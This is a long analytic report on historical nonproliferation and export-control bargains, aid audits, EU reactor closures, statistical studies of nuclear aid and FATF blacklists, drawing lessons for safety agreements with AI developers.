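| Case | How specific the promise was | Whether benefits came in stages | Whether the United States could withdraw them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral states | High: five elements and a list of goods | Yes, one licensing privilege at a time | Yes, by changing its own regulations |
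| Russia | High for the Indian engines, low for exports in general | Partly, through the launch quota | Launches yes; the space station only at a high cost to itself |
| China | Low at first, higher with each pledge | No, each pledge lifted a set of sanctions at once | Yes, and it did so repeatedly |
| India | High for the number of reactors, with the choice left to India | No, the waiver came in one decision | Its own trade yes; other countries' trade no |

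Specific promises were easier to keep and to judge than general ones. Russia withheld specific know-how from one buyer, and India listed 14 reactors that anyone could count. General promises to follow guidelines led to trouble in both the Russian and Chinese cases, because they depended on many companies and the parties interpreted the text differently.

From the group's point of view, the benefits to the neutral states were the best timed. Finland received its first licensing privileges within three months of the exchange of letters and others over the next two years, so it always had something to gain by continuing. India, by contrast, received its waiver in September 2008 but had until 2014 to finish placing its reactors under safeguards. It kept to the schedule, but the United States had already used up much of its bargaining power.

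China's case shows that being able to withdraw a benefit isn't enough by itself. The United States withdrew satellite launches within a year of restoring them, but this did not stop the exports. China had other uses for its rockets, and Chinese companies had profitable customers for missile parts. Withdrawal also becomes harder when several suppliers are involved. American law provides for ending nuclear trade with India if it tests a weapon, but revoking the Nuclear Suppliers Group's waiver would take a consensus of its members, so a single member with reactors to sell could prevent it. A coalition of governments offering AI developers access to its markets would do well to decide in advance who can suspend that access, and by what vote.

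### Which states received an offer

A serious weakness of the comparison is that American officials mostly made offers to states likely to cooperate anyway. South Korea had no direct trade with the countries on CoCom's embargo list because it regarded them as channels to North Korea, so it gave up little by accepting CoCom's rules. Finland's security police had worked against Soviet technology spies since the 1970s, and Finnish industrialists wanted closer links with Western Europe. Russia in 1993 was looking for Western money and acceptance. The Bush administration saw India as a future partner against China and trusted its export record. Pakistan, whose best-known nuclear scientist had run a smuggling network, received no such offer.

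China had stronger reasons to refuse. It wanted to arm Pakistan as a counterweight to India, and its companies made money from missile sales. Its record is the worst of the four and its early promises were the vaguest, but the vagueness may not have caused the bad record. A government that intends to keep exporting will insist on loose wording. Likewise, the neutral states could accept detailed rules because they meant to follow most of them. Four cases can't separate the effect of a well-designed deal from that of a willing partner, and statistical studies of many more countries face the same problem.

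Changes within each case are more informative than comparisons between cases. Rauma-Repola refused to drop its Soviet business until the United States combined a licence freeze with an offer, and then it built no more submersibles. Russia defended its contract with India for more than a year before it withdrew the know-how. India let inspectors into eight reactors that it had previously kept closed to them. China published a control list after a long period without one. In each case the outsider made a concession it had previously been unwilling to make, and the timing suggests that the deal was a large part of the reason. There is much weaker evidence that a deal changed an outsider's general attitude to the rules.

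None of the four cases is a good test of an outsider that profits from other countries' restraint. The National Academies worried in the 1980s that a country might stay out of the export-control system and sell what the members would not. The only remedy they saw was for members to strictly control their own exports to that country. An AI developer that attracts customers because its models lack its competitors' restrictions would be in a similar position. Access to licences or markets might still interest it, but the offer would have to be worth more than the business it gains by staying outside.

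## Audits of aid for weapons security and reactor safety

After the Soviet Union broke up, Western governments paid for two large programmes that resemble safety deals more closely than the trade bargains with Finland or India do. One helped the successor states guard and destroy nuclear weapons, and the other made Soviet-designed power reactors safer. The donors asked for something in return in both cases, and auditors kept checking what they got because the money was public.

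### The right to inspect American aid

In 1991 Congress passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that let the president spend money on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The Department of Defense ran most of the resulting programme, officially called Cooperative Threat Reduction. By 2001 it had committed more than $2.5 billion, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2001). (GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, audits federal spending for Congress.)

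GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, testimony to Congress in 2003, counted 463 Russian nuclear submarines, long-range bombers and strategic missiles that the programme had destroyed. By 2013 the programme's own tally had reached about 7,600 deactivated warheads and 900 land-based intercontinental missiles. The 2013 totals include weapons from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which had sent all the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia by 1996.

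The law set broad political conditions on the aid. Each year the president had to certify that a recipient was committed to goals such as observing arms control agreements and helping the United States verify the destruction of weapons. When the Bush administration could not certify Russia in 2002, new projects stalled until Congress let the president waive the requirement.

The conditions on individual projects had more practical effect. Each recipient signed an agreement letting the United States check whether the aid was used as intended, and further agreements set the procedure for particular projects. American teams had to give 30 days' notice and could audit each project at most three times a year. They could inspect what the United States had supplied but not the rest of the arsenal.

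Russia would not let Americans into its warhead storage sites, so the two governments agreed to audit the equipment there through photographs. An American team met Russian officials away from the site and gave them cameras, film and a unique label. The Russians photographed the equipment with the label in view, and the team compared the pictures with its inventory. Russia also brought some of the railcars that carried warheads to another location for the Americans to see. These checks, an early form of managed access, satisfied the Pentagon that the equipment was where it should be, but they could not show how Russian guards used it day to day.

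Disputes continued even under these rules. From 1999 Russia refused to admit audit teams to sites where it was destroying missiles, bombers and submarines, or to a storage facility for nuclear material. The Pentagon considered this a breach of the agreements. It carried out 14 of the 23 audits it had planned across the former Soviet Union for 2000. Russia seems to have objected less to working visits than to audits. Programme managers could usually still visit the same sites. Recipients refused only nine of the 361 visits that contractors who maintained American equipment had scheduled between May 2000 and April 2001, all nine in Russia.

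GAO concluded that the Pentagon could account for at least 95% of the aid by value. Most of the rest was equipment at the most sensitive sites, which Americans could not enter.

A change in the type of aid probably gave the Pentagon more control than the audits did. Equipment such as cranes and trucks fell from 45% of the aid in 1994 to less than 1% by 2000, and most of the money went instead to fixed-price contracts for services, such as dismantling a submarine. The contractor received each payment only after an American representative had accepted the work. The Pentagon could therefore refuse to pay for unfinished work, whereas it could only ask to see equipment it had already handed over.

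### Securing nuclear material

Destroying a missile requires little knowledge of the rest of the arsenal, but whoever designs the alarms for a building full of plutonium has to know its layout, the guards' routine and the weak points. The Department of Energy, which began helping Russia protect such buildings in 1993, therefore could not give much help without access.

The results depended heavily on who controlled the building. Fox News' *Russia's Nukes May Be Vulnerable*, a report on a GAO audit, says the department had finished work at 14 of 133 buildings in Russia's weapons complex, but at 85 of 110 navy buildings. Russia would not let the department visit or start work at nearly three-quarters of the weapons complex buildings. The donor and the kind of help were the same, so the difference probably came from what each organisation had to hide. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, an audit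 from 2001, also found that secrecy was delaying work on several hundred tonnes of nuclear material. By 2003 the department had helped protect 32% of Russia's weapons-usable material.

GAO told Congress in 2003 that Russia had failed to pay the operating costs of security equipment it had received at some sites, so the Department of Energy planned to spend another $171 million on upkeep. The department later concentrated on preparing Russia to take over the upkeep. Its teams rated 25 sites on seven elements of upkeep, such as training, spare parts and testing. Between a 2010 review and the last assessments, most of them from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings rose by about half and the number of low ratings fell by about half, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020).

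### Why Russia ended the arrangement

The 1992 agreement that provided the legal basis for the Nunn-Lugar work in Russia expired in June 2013. Russia had announced in October 2012 that it would not renew it in the same form. The United States was still willing to pay, and the Obama administration had asked for about $880 million for threat reduction and nonproliferation work in the former Soviet Union in the 2013 budget year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*.

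Russia's complaints concerned sovereignty as well as money. It disliked the terms on taxes and on liability, the latter of which protected American contractors if something went wrong. The Stanley Foundation's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation*, a summary of an expert meeting in October 2014, adds that Russian officials had never liked the site visits. Some participants thought Russia might accept visits more readily if its own experts could make similar ones in the United States.

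A narrower agreement replaced the old one in 2013. Russia objected less to its terms on liability and tax, but the agreement did not cover the Russian Ministry of Defence, so joint work on guarding warheads ended. Work on securing nuclear material continued until December 2014, when Russia stopped nearly all of it after the United States imposed sanctions over Ukraine.

Russia's finances help explain the timing. It badly needed the money in 1992, but twenty years later it could pay for its own nuclear security, and accepting aid still meant admitting foreign inspectors and looking like a dependant. In terms of the participation condition, the benefits had shrunk but the drawbacks of disclosure had not. The United States had also suspended joint work on nuclear energy and science, which Russia wanted, while hoping to continue the security work that mattered more to Washington. Several participants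 at the 2014 meeting doubted that this could work.

Russia stopped being open about security at its sites almost as soon as the cooperation ended. At one site, several kilometres of new fencing, sensors and guard towers were still incomplete, and the American team never learned whether Russia had finished them. By 2020 the American government knew little about security at any of the 25 sites, and Russia refused to let GAO interview its officials. Outside experts thought the sites had probably kept up their defences against intruders but were unlikely to be protecting the material adequately from their own staff.

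Some of the help lasted. Russia kept improving its nuclear security regulations, and dozens of small Russian firms were competing in a field that once had a single state-sponsored company. A safety deal with an AI developer could end the same way, where the developer keeps the tests and the trained staff but stops sharing its scores.

### Grants for reactors that donors wanted closed

The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe, so neighbouring countries had a strong interest in the remaining Soviet-designed reactors. Western experts worried most about 14 RBMKs, the Chernobyl type, and 11 VVER 440/230s, an early pressurised-water design. None of these 25 reactors had a containment structure, the heavy shell that holds in radioactive material after an accident, and the experts thought bringing them up to Western standards would cost too much.

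In July 1992 the G7 countries agreed on a programme of urgent repairs, training and support for regulators. They wanted the worst reactors closed as soon as practicable, but set no dates and did not make the aid conditional on closure. By late 1999 donors had contributed about $1.9 billion, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2000).

The G7 set stricter terms for part of the money. In 1993 it created the Nuclear Safety Account, a fund at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) for urgent improvements. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Ukraine accepted grants on the understanding that they would close their high-risk reactors under certain conditions.

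Bulgaria received $28 million for equipment at Kozloduy, where it had four of these reactors. In 1993 it promised to close them in stages if it had enough replacement energy. GAO's account of the timetable is inconsistent. The main text says all four would close by 1998, but an appendix says only that Bulgaria would begin decommissioning two of them that year. Bulgaria did neither because it had not found the money for other power sources, and all four were still running in 2000.

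Lithuania's $38 million grant paid for improvements at Ignalina, which had two large RBMK reactors. Lithuania agreed in 1994 to stop producing electricity at one of them by mid-1998 unless its own safety authority granted a new licence. The authority did, and Lithuania kept the reactor running without breaking the agreement. An AI developer would be making much the same promise if it agreed to withdraw a model unless its own safety board approved it.

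Russia gave no closing dates. It accepted grants for three plants and agreed to carry out safety analyses and decide on further operation based on the results. The EBRD concluded in 1998 that the Russian regulator did not feel bound by these conditions.

The grants were also tiny compared with the cost of closure. A 1993 study by the World Bank and other institutions estimated that replacing all the highest-risk reactors would cost about $21 billion, or roughly $840 million each. Bulgaria's grant came to $7 million per reactor. A bank official told GAO that the grants were too small to determine a country's decision. They could pay for safety equipment, but it was unrealistic to expect them to bring about closure as well.

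### Whether the upgrades prolonged operation

Safety experts from Austria, Finland, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the IAEA told GAO that the aid had encouraged operators to keep the dangerous reactors running. In May 1999 Russia's economy minister thanked the donors for helping to modernise its plants, including those the donors wanted closed. This resembles risk compensation. If an upgrade halves a reactor's yearly chance of an accident but the reactor then runs for more than twice as long, the total chance of an accident rises.

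The criticism depends on what the operators would have done without the upgrades. Many experts also told GAO that countries would run the reactors for as long as it paid to do so. If that is right, most reactors would have stayed open anyway, and the aid made them safer. The State Department's coordinator said the donors had judged the immediate danger serious enough to justify helping, and had only later recognised that the help might encourage countries to keep the reactors running.

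Donors tried to make reactors safer without extending their operating lives. In June 1999 the Department of Energy refused to replace a steam valve at a Russian plant because a new one could extend the plant's operation. But it had also set aside about $8.5 million to teach Western maintenance methods to the staff of RBMK plants, and good maintenance makes a reactor last longer. Safety help for AI developers poses the same difficulty when it also makes their systems more capable.

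Armenia shows how long this problem can last. It shut its two reactors in 1989, after an earthquake, and restarted one in 1995 because it was short of electricity. In 2008 the European Commission decided that the reactor could not fully meet international standards and should close as soon as possible. Yet between 2014 and 2024 it allocated more than €15 million to the plant or its regulator for safety upgrades and for extending the reactor's life, most recently to 2031. The European Court of Auditors' *International nuclear safety cooperation* (2026) found that this contradicted the Commission's own aim. The Commission also paid for emergency generators built for the plant when its rules excluded supplying equipment to operators. The regulator formally owned the generators.

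### Closure as a condition of joining the European Union

The reactors in Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia closed after the European Union made closure a condition of membership. The effect of this condition is clearest in Slovakia, which had no closure grant when it agreed in late 1999 to shut two reactors at Bohunice. The three countries closed eight reactors between 2002 and 2009, two to nine years before the end of their design lives, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU Financial Assistance for the Decommissioning of Nuclear Plants* (2011). They gave up 37 years of reactor operation: 16 at Kozloduy, 17 at Ignalina and 4 at Bohunice.

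The outcomes for all 25 of the highest-risk reactors suggest how much membership mattered:

| Country | Reactors | What donors offered for closure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 4 | Safety grant, then EU membership and aid | Closed 2002 and 2006 |
| Lithuania | 2 | Safety grant, then EU membership and aid | Closed 2004 and 2009 |
| Slovakia | 2 | EU membership, then aid | Closed 2006 and 2008 |
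| Ukraine | 1 | About $2.3 billion in expected loans and grants | Closed 2000 |
| Armenia | 1 | Possible loan of about $70 million | Running, with an extension to 2031 |
| Russia | 15 | No offer tied to a closing date | Some closed with age; two at Kola have licences into the 2030s |

Countries that could join the EU also differed from Russia and Armenia in that they were turning towards Western Europe and expected new investment. But Lithuania had as much reason as any of them to refuse to close its reactors, since nuclear power supplied 83% of its electricity in 1997. It did not close one reactor in return for a $38 million grant, but it later closed both to join the EU.

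Alongside membership, the EU promised money for dismantling the plants and replacing the lost power. The total was due to reach €3.8 billion by 2020, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU nuclear decommissioning assistance programmes in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia* (2016). For Kozloduy alone, a support fund run by the EBRD had received more than €1.2 billion by the end of 2023, over 40 times the original safety grant. This makes it difficult to separate the effect of membership from that of the money.

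### The order of help and promises

Under the Nuclear Safety Account, governments received help first and were expected to close their reactors years later. Once the equipment was in place, the bank had little left to withhold, and exceptions in the agreements let governments postpone closure without openly breaching them. Donors could have released the money in stages, but the grants were so small that the final instalment would still have been worth less than a few more years of electricity.

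The EBRD approved a $215 million loan to Ukraine towards two reactors to replace Chernobyl. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the loan required confirmation that Chernobyl had closed permanently, and the plant's last working reactor shut in December 2000, after the loan was approved. This condition protected the bank, but Ukraine still faced the loan's other conditions after giving up its strongest bargaining position. Ukraine rejected the terms in 2001 and finished the reactors mainly with its own and Russian money.

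Membership combined a legal promise with a long series of payments. Four of the eight reactors closed only after their countries had joined, when the EU could no longer refuse them entry. The promise survived two serious tests. In a referendum in October 2008, almost nine in ten Lithuanian voters wanted to keep the second Ignalina reactor open, but turnout was too low for the result to count. In January 2009, during a cut in Russian gas supplies, Slovakia's government decided to restart a reactor at Bohunice but did not do so. The closure dates were part of the accession treaties, so breaking them would have put each country in conflict with a union it depended on for trade and money.

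The EU had less influence over the dismantling that followed. Between 2011 and 2016, Lithuania's completion date slipped nine years to 2038, and the European Court of Auditors found that the funding did not give countries the right incentives to finish on time and control costs. Closure had a date, and anyone could see whether a reactor was running, but the schedule for dismantling was flexible and the EU paid most of the bill even when the work was late.

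The Nunn-Lugar programme depended less on making Russia do something it opposed. Russia already had to destroy many of its missiles under arms control treaties and did not want thieves to steal its plutonium, so the United States mainly had to ensure that its money went to the agreed work, which it did well by paying on completion. But its only leverage over access was the prospect of more aid, which stopped working when Russia no longer wanted aid.

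Few groups offering AI safety deals will have a benefit as valuable as EU membership to offer. Long-term access to a large market might come closest, particularly if the group sets a visible requirement with a deadline and withholds some of the benefit until the developer meets it.

### Limits of the audits

Auditors were good at finding out whether equipment existed. In October 2000 an American manager visited a weapons elimination site in Ukraine, saw 16 of its 33 American dump trucks and checked the rest on paper. In December an audit team saw 17 and also checked the rest on paper. Neither visit was meant to assess whether the project was a sensible way to destroy weapons.

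The reactor programmes had the same weakness. The Department of Energy reported that it had trained more than 6,000 operators and installed seven simulators. But the plants had only recently begun to record standard safety data, so nobody had a baseline for measuring the effect. Some countries instead calculated the risk of an accident. American experts considered Lithuania's figures for Ignalina misleading, because such calculations can vary widely with the data and methods used.

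The European Court of Auditors had already complained about this in the 1990s. According to *EU's eastern safety work attacked* in Nuclear Engineering International, the Court's president said that at the end of 1997 it was impossible to judge whether safety had improved at all. The Commission accepted some of the Court's criticisms and disputed others. In 2026 the Court still found that the Commission mostly monitored what its projects delivered rather than whether they improved safety.

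Even good safety data would not show what would have happened without the aid. Russia would have scrapped some of the 463 submarines, bombers and missiles anyway, because they were old and treaties required it. It might have done so more slowly, or left the remains poorly guarded. The aid may also have prevented thefts that nobody can count.

Recipients who praise a programme may be hoping for more equipment, and auditors are employed to look for waste. Staff at the Khmelnytskyi plant in Ukraine told GAO that training on an American simulator had helped them handle a real incident without shutting down the reactor, saving $600,000 in electricity sales. This is one of the few reports of the aid changing what happened during an emergency, but it comes from the plant that received the simulator, and the saving is in revenue, which doesn't measure safety.

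## Statistical studies of nuclear aid, capacity-building and blacklists

Statistical studies give somewhat better evidence than audits of what would have happened without aid, because they compare many countries, some that received aid and some that did not. Most treat each country in each year as one observation, called a country-year. Political scientists have used this method to study whether peaceful nuclear aid spreads nuclear weapons, and whether help or pressure leads governments to adopt rules that others wrote.

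### Civil nuclear agreements

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 in which one country promised nuclear technology, materials or know-how to another for peaceful use. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. The result held even for help that suppliers considered harmless, such as training scientists, and Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

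*The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann's 2008 thesis, sets out the proposed explanation in two steps. First, aid creates trained people and a government agency with an interest in nuclear projects, which makes leaders more willing to consider weapons. Second, the same people and equipment make weapons easier to build. For example, the machines hospitals use to break up kidney stones need a high-precision electronic switch that can also detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1998 Iraq ordered several of these machines with 120 extra switches as spare parts. Germany approved the machines, but the spare switches never arrived.

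However, an agreement is only a promise of help, and many led to little. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, later pointed out that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began to build a power reactor. If those countries became more likely to seek weapons, power reactors can't be the reason.

### Whether the aid or the ambition came first

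The more serious difficulty is that a government that already wants weapons has a good reason to ask for civil nuclear aid. In an invented example, 20 of 100 countries want a bomb, and 40% of those 20 will start a weapons programme whether or not they receive aid. The other 80 never will. If 15 of the 20 obtain aid, along with 20 of the 80, then six of the 35 aided countries start a programme (17%), against two of the 65 unaided ones (3%). Aid appears to multiply the risk more than fivefold, although it has no effect.

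Suppliers' caution can bias the comparison in the opposite direction, making aid look safer than it is. Suppose aid doubles the chance that a country that wants the bomb will start a programme, from 40% to 80%, but suppliers help only five of the 20 countries that want it and 75 of the 80 that don't. Four of the 80 aided countries then start a programme (5%), compared with six of the 20 unaided ones (30%), so aid appears to make a programme less likely.

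Fuhrmann's thesis also examines why suppliers gave aid, which helps show which of these is closer to the truth. Suppliers favoured allies and countries with which they shared an enemy. States pursuing weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology, and states that had legally renounced them were less likely to. This is nearly the reverse of what the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised. It also makes the first illusion a real possibility, because a country with a dangerous neighbour has a reason to want a bomb and also attracts help from the neighbour's other enemies.

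To deal with the problem, Fuhrmann controlled for other known causes of weapons programmes, repeated the analysis with a second set of programme dates, and added short case studies of India and Pakistan. Case studies can show that the aid came first, as it did in India, where Canadian cooperation began in 1955 and the first nuclear test followed in 1974. But the timing does not show why a government accepted the aid. Sweden set up its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a weapons programme, long before it had a power reactor.

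Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues replied to the article in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), and Fuhrmann answered in the same exchange. Kroenig's book *Exporting the Bomb*, published that year, linked the spread of weapons to a much narrower kind of help: bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel. If Kroenig is right, suppliers can keep training scientists and selling reactors as long as they withhold a short list of items, but if Fuhrmann is right, withholding any such list would not be enough.

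### The IAEA's technical cooperation

The IAEA runs a technical cooperation programme that gives its member states training, equipment and expert advice. Governments propose the projects, most of which concern medicine, farming or water. A smaller share concerns the nuclear fuel cycle, from mining uranium to handling used fuel. A state can take part without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the programme is one of the few long-running examples of an international agency giving technical help to states outside a treaty.

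*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) found that, since 1972, states receiving fuel-cycle help from the IAEA were more likely to decide to seek nuclear weapons. Separating this help from other kinds of aid was useful, because a link between aid for cancer clinics and the pursuit of weapons would have suggested that something other than the aid was responsible. But separating them can't rule out the main alternative explanation, which is that a government already planning a bomb would ask for fuel-cycle projects in particular.

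Politics also affects who gets the aid. Countries that disagree with the United States are more likely to receive technical cooperation, and receive more of it, while they sit on the IAEA's board or after they make significant concessions on nonproliferation. When aid rewards a concession, it goes to a country that has just become less likely to seek weapons, so studies would understate any harm the aid does. The two biases have opposite effects on the estimates, and nobody has shown which is larger.

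### Power reactors

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looked at reactors that countries had actually built or begun to build, instead of agreements and aid projects. The main sample covers 1954 to 2000. The number of programmes started in each row below follows from Miller's rates:

| Power reactors in the country | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Chance per year |
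|---|---|---|---|
| None operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| At least one operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

By the broader definition, countries with a nuclear energy programme were about two and a half times as likely to start a weapons programme in a given year. But they were also richer and more industrialised, which makes a weapons programme more feasible with or without reactors. Once Miller allowed for income and industrial capacity, the odds were 1.4 times as high, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity itself multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of Miller's nine main models, energy programmes were associated with a lower risk of weapons programmes, but the association was not statistically significant in any of the nine.

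Miller also asked whether reactors help a country finish a bomb once it has started. Of the nine states that had a nuclear energy programme while they pursued weapons, four succeeded (44%), compared with three of the eight without one (38%). These figures count North Korea as having no energy programme, although a foreign consortium briefly worked on building a power reactor there. Counting it as having one changes the rates to 50% and 29%.

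These results are limited by how few events they rest on. Four weapons programmes in 780 country-years are compatible with a true yearly rate anywhere from about 0.14% to 1.3%, by a standard calculation that treats the years as independent. The upper figure is more than six times the rate for countries without reactors. Iran's reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began, and when Miller dropped Iran from the simplest model, a result that had been close to statistical significance no longer was. Miller acknowledged the small numbers but replied that the conventional view predicts a large effect, and most of the estimates were small and negative. That is a fair answer to the claim that reactors are a major cause of proliferation, but it doesn't show that they are harmless.

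Miller compared each country's reactors with its weapons activity a year later, so that a weapons programme would not be attributed to a reactor begun after it. Miller also considered whether suppliers had kept reactors away from the riskiest countries, as in the second invented example. Governments had tried to stop Libya and Iran from building power reactors, but succeeded only with Libya. Both countries had already started weapons programmes. Miller found little sign that such refusals were common, though the data can't rule out other differences in motive.

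### Why reactors might restrain their owners

Miller's explanation is that reactors make a bomb technically easier but politically harder to build. A country with reactors imports fuel and parts, employs known specialists and usually admits inspectors, so foreign governments have more to watch. Miller tested this on 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking weapons. The analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15% of the assessments of countries with power reactors built or under construction, and in 52% of the others. But they overestimated the first group's progress 48% of the time, so they were not much more accurate about it overall. An outsider that opens up may therefore attract more false alarms as well as more detection, which would raise both r and q in the compliance condition. The sample may also be skewed, since governments choose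 what to declassify.

The second restraint is dependence. At a 1977 meeting on American demands over Taiwan's nuclear programme, most Taiwanese officials said that Taiwan had to accept them, because reactors would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden had meant to use its own reactors to make plutonium for weapons. By 1963 its nuclear officials had decided that reactors running on American enriched uranium made more financial sense, and the fuel came with American inspections. The United States kept the price low to encourage this choice. In Miller's data, countries seeking weapons faced American sanctions in 29% of the years when they had an energy programme, against 9% of the years when they did not.

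Taiwan and Sweden are easy cases, as Miller accepted, because both were friendly to the United States. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all acquired nuclear weapons while they had energy programmes. None of the four faced enough pressure from sanctions to stop, because Washington never imposed them, waived them for other reasons, or tied them to a separate dispute that ending the weapons programme would not have settled.

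This explanation could reconcile Miller with Fuhrmann and with Brown and Kaplow. A cooperation agreement or an IAEA training course spreads knowledge, but it attracts little attention and a government can lose it without much harm. A power reactor attracts attention for decades and needs supplies throughout. Miller suggested this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly by comparing large and small aid projects in one model. It would also mean that reactors looked safe partly because suppliers took precautions, so the results don't support aid without conditions. From 1978, for example, the United States sold nuclear goods only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their facilities.

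Some aid may also make a weapons programme less competent. Hymans (2011), drawing on the history of Yugoslavia, argued that civil cooperation may often "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's capacity to build weapons. For instance, scientists who train abroad make foreign contacts, and some leave for good. A dataset that records only whether a country received help can't easily capture this effect.

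These studies give a standards group some reason to worry about small, specialised help that leaves the recipient independent, and less reason to worry about help the recipient must keep coming back for. The evidence for the second point is weaker than the confident titles of the papers on both sides suggest.

### Export controls: lack of capacity or lack of interest

A government may fail to adopt a rule because it lacks the staff and money to carry it out, or because it does not want the rule. Help should work in the first case, and pressure or payment in the second. Since 2004 a UN Security Council resolution has required every state to control exports that could help build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, yet many states have been slow to do so or have adopted controls that they do not enforce.

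*Complying by Denying* (Stinnett, Early and colleagues, 2011) used data on about 30 countries to test whether a government's capacity or its interests better explained how developed its export-control system was. Capacity explained more of the differences. A poor state with a small customs service tended to have weak controls even if it had nothing to gain from lax ones.

This result is encouraging for providers of technical assistance, but it rests on a small sample and on a comparison that favours capacity. Researchers can measure national income and the quality of administration fairly well, but not how willing a government is to catch its own exporters, so statistical models tend to underweight willingness. Capacity and willingness also grow together. A government that cares about export controls hires inspectors, and its capacity then looks like the cause of the outcome. The outcome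 also doesn't include how often officials refuse a sale, which was the main complaint about China after it published its control list.

A lack of capacity could well keep a smaller AI company out of an agreement if it releases capable models with only a handful of safety staff. It is probably not the obstacle for the largest developers, which employ more specialists than most governments.

### The money-laundering list

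The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and added terrorist financing to its work after the September 2001 attacks. It began with 16 members, all rich countries, and had 39 by 2019, according to GCSP's *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but it has countries worldwide evaluated, many of them through regional partner bodies, and publishes the names of those that fall short. A "blacklist" covers the worst cases, and a "grey list" covers countries that have agreed to fix their problems by set dates. Either list can include countries that are not members of the task force.

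Morse (2019) argued in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that the Financial Action Task Force's lists influence governments through banks and investors. They treat a listing as information about risk and may restrict the listed country's access to capital, which gives governments that compete for foreign money a reason to change their laws. Morse found that after the task force expanded its listing in 2010, listed countries criminalized terrorist financing to its standard faster than unlisted countries did.

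The comparison has its own selection problem, because the task force lists countries with bad laws, and those countries have the most left to change. Listed countries also receive a detailed plan with deadlines, often with foreign experts to help carry it out, and their officials face embarrassment among their peers. We therefore can't tell from a faster change in the law how much the banks contributed.

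Later work has tested the banking explanation more directly, with conflicting results. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021), a preliminary conference paper, reported results that call it into question, in line with some earlier findings. But *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduces capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its national income on average. Such estimates depend heavily on which flows researchers count and how they predict what would have happened without the listing.

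Blacklists could work even if little money leaves the listed countries. A finance minister who believes that banks will leave may change the law before they do, and the data would then show a new law and no loss of capital. If banks do withdraw, the lists will keep working as long as banks care about risk. But if governments respond mainly to the fear of withdrawal, the lists could stop working once enough governments notice that being listed does little harm.

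New laws are also a weak measure of success. In 2013 the task force itself began to assess whether countries' systems worked in practice, as well as whether the right laws existed. Stricter rules have also made banks more reluctant to finance trade with developing countries, which hurts exporters who have never laundered money.

A public list of AI developers that had refused outside testing would need other companies, such as insurers, cloud companies or large business customers, to act on it as banks act on the task force's list. Karnofsky's imaginary agency relied on a similar mechanism when it endorsed careful companies. Banks have a strong reason to heed the task force because regulators can fine them heavily for handling criminal money. A company that buys AI services has no comparable reason to avoid a listed developer unless the law makes the buyer liable for the resulting harm.

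### Help, pressure and dependence

Studies of pressure have the same problem as studies of aid, but it usually biases the results in the opposite direction. Miller (2014) argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that American sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes look like a failure because their successes are invisible. The threat of sanctions has been credible since the late 1970s, so most governments that depended on the United States did not start a programme. The governments that did start one had the least to lose from sanctions, which then failed to stop them. A study that counts only the sanctions that were imposed will therefore find almost nothing but failures.

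The money-laundering lists show a similar pattern. Iran and North Korea have spent years on the strictest list, and both already had little access to foreign banks. A developer with its own chips, its own capital and customers outside the group's markets would be in much the same position.

None of these studies compares help and pressure on the same countries, so they don't show which works better. They do support the more limited conclusion that each works on a different obstacle. Help is more promising where a government would follow the rule if it could, as the export-control results suggest, and pressure where the target depends on something outsiders control. The two can also support each other over time. Cheap American fuel benefited Sweden at first, then gave the United States leverage once Swedish reactors needed it. A country that foresees this may refuse the help, as Pakistan did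 when it suspected that American locks contained an off switch.

### From many states to a few companies

The nuclear studies covered about 6,200 country-years but still depended on 15 weapons programmes. There are far fewer leading AI developers than countries. Suppose six of twelve developers accepted a safety deal, and four of the twelve later had a serious incident. If one of those four had a deal and three did not, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. Even if none of the four had a deal, chance would produce a split that extreme, in either direction, about 6% of the time. More years of data would help only a little, because the industry changes so quickly that a company's record from three years earlier may describe a different business.

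The twelve would not be independent of each other either. AI companies hire each other's staff, copy each other's policies and release models in response to each other. If one accepts outside testing under a deal and the rest follow to keep their customers, a comparison between them will show no effect, even though the deal changed them all. Countries also influence each other's decisions to start weapons programmes, but rarely within weeks.

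Outcomes are also harder to define for AI. Researchers disagree about when India or Iran began to pursue a bomb, but they agree on what a bomb is and roughly who has one. They have no similar agreement on what counts as a safe AI developer. A dataset would probably have to use published policies or test reports, which a company can produce without changing much else, just as a government can pass laws against terrorist financing without changing much else.

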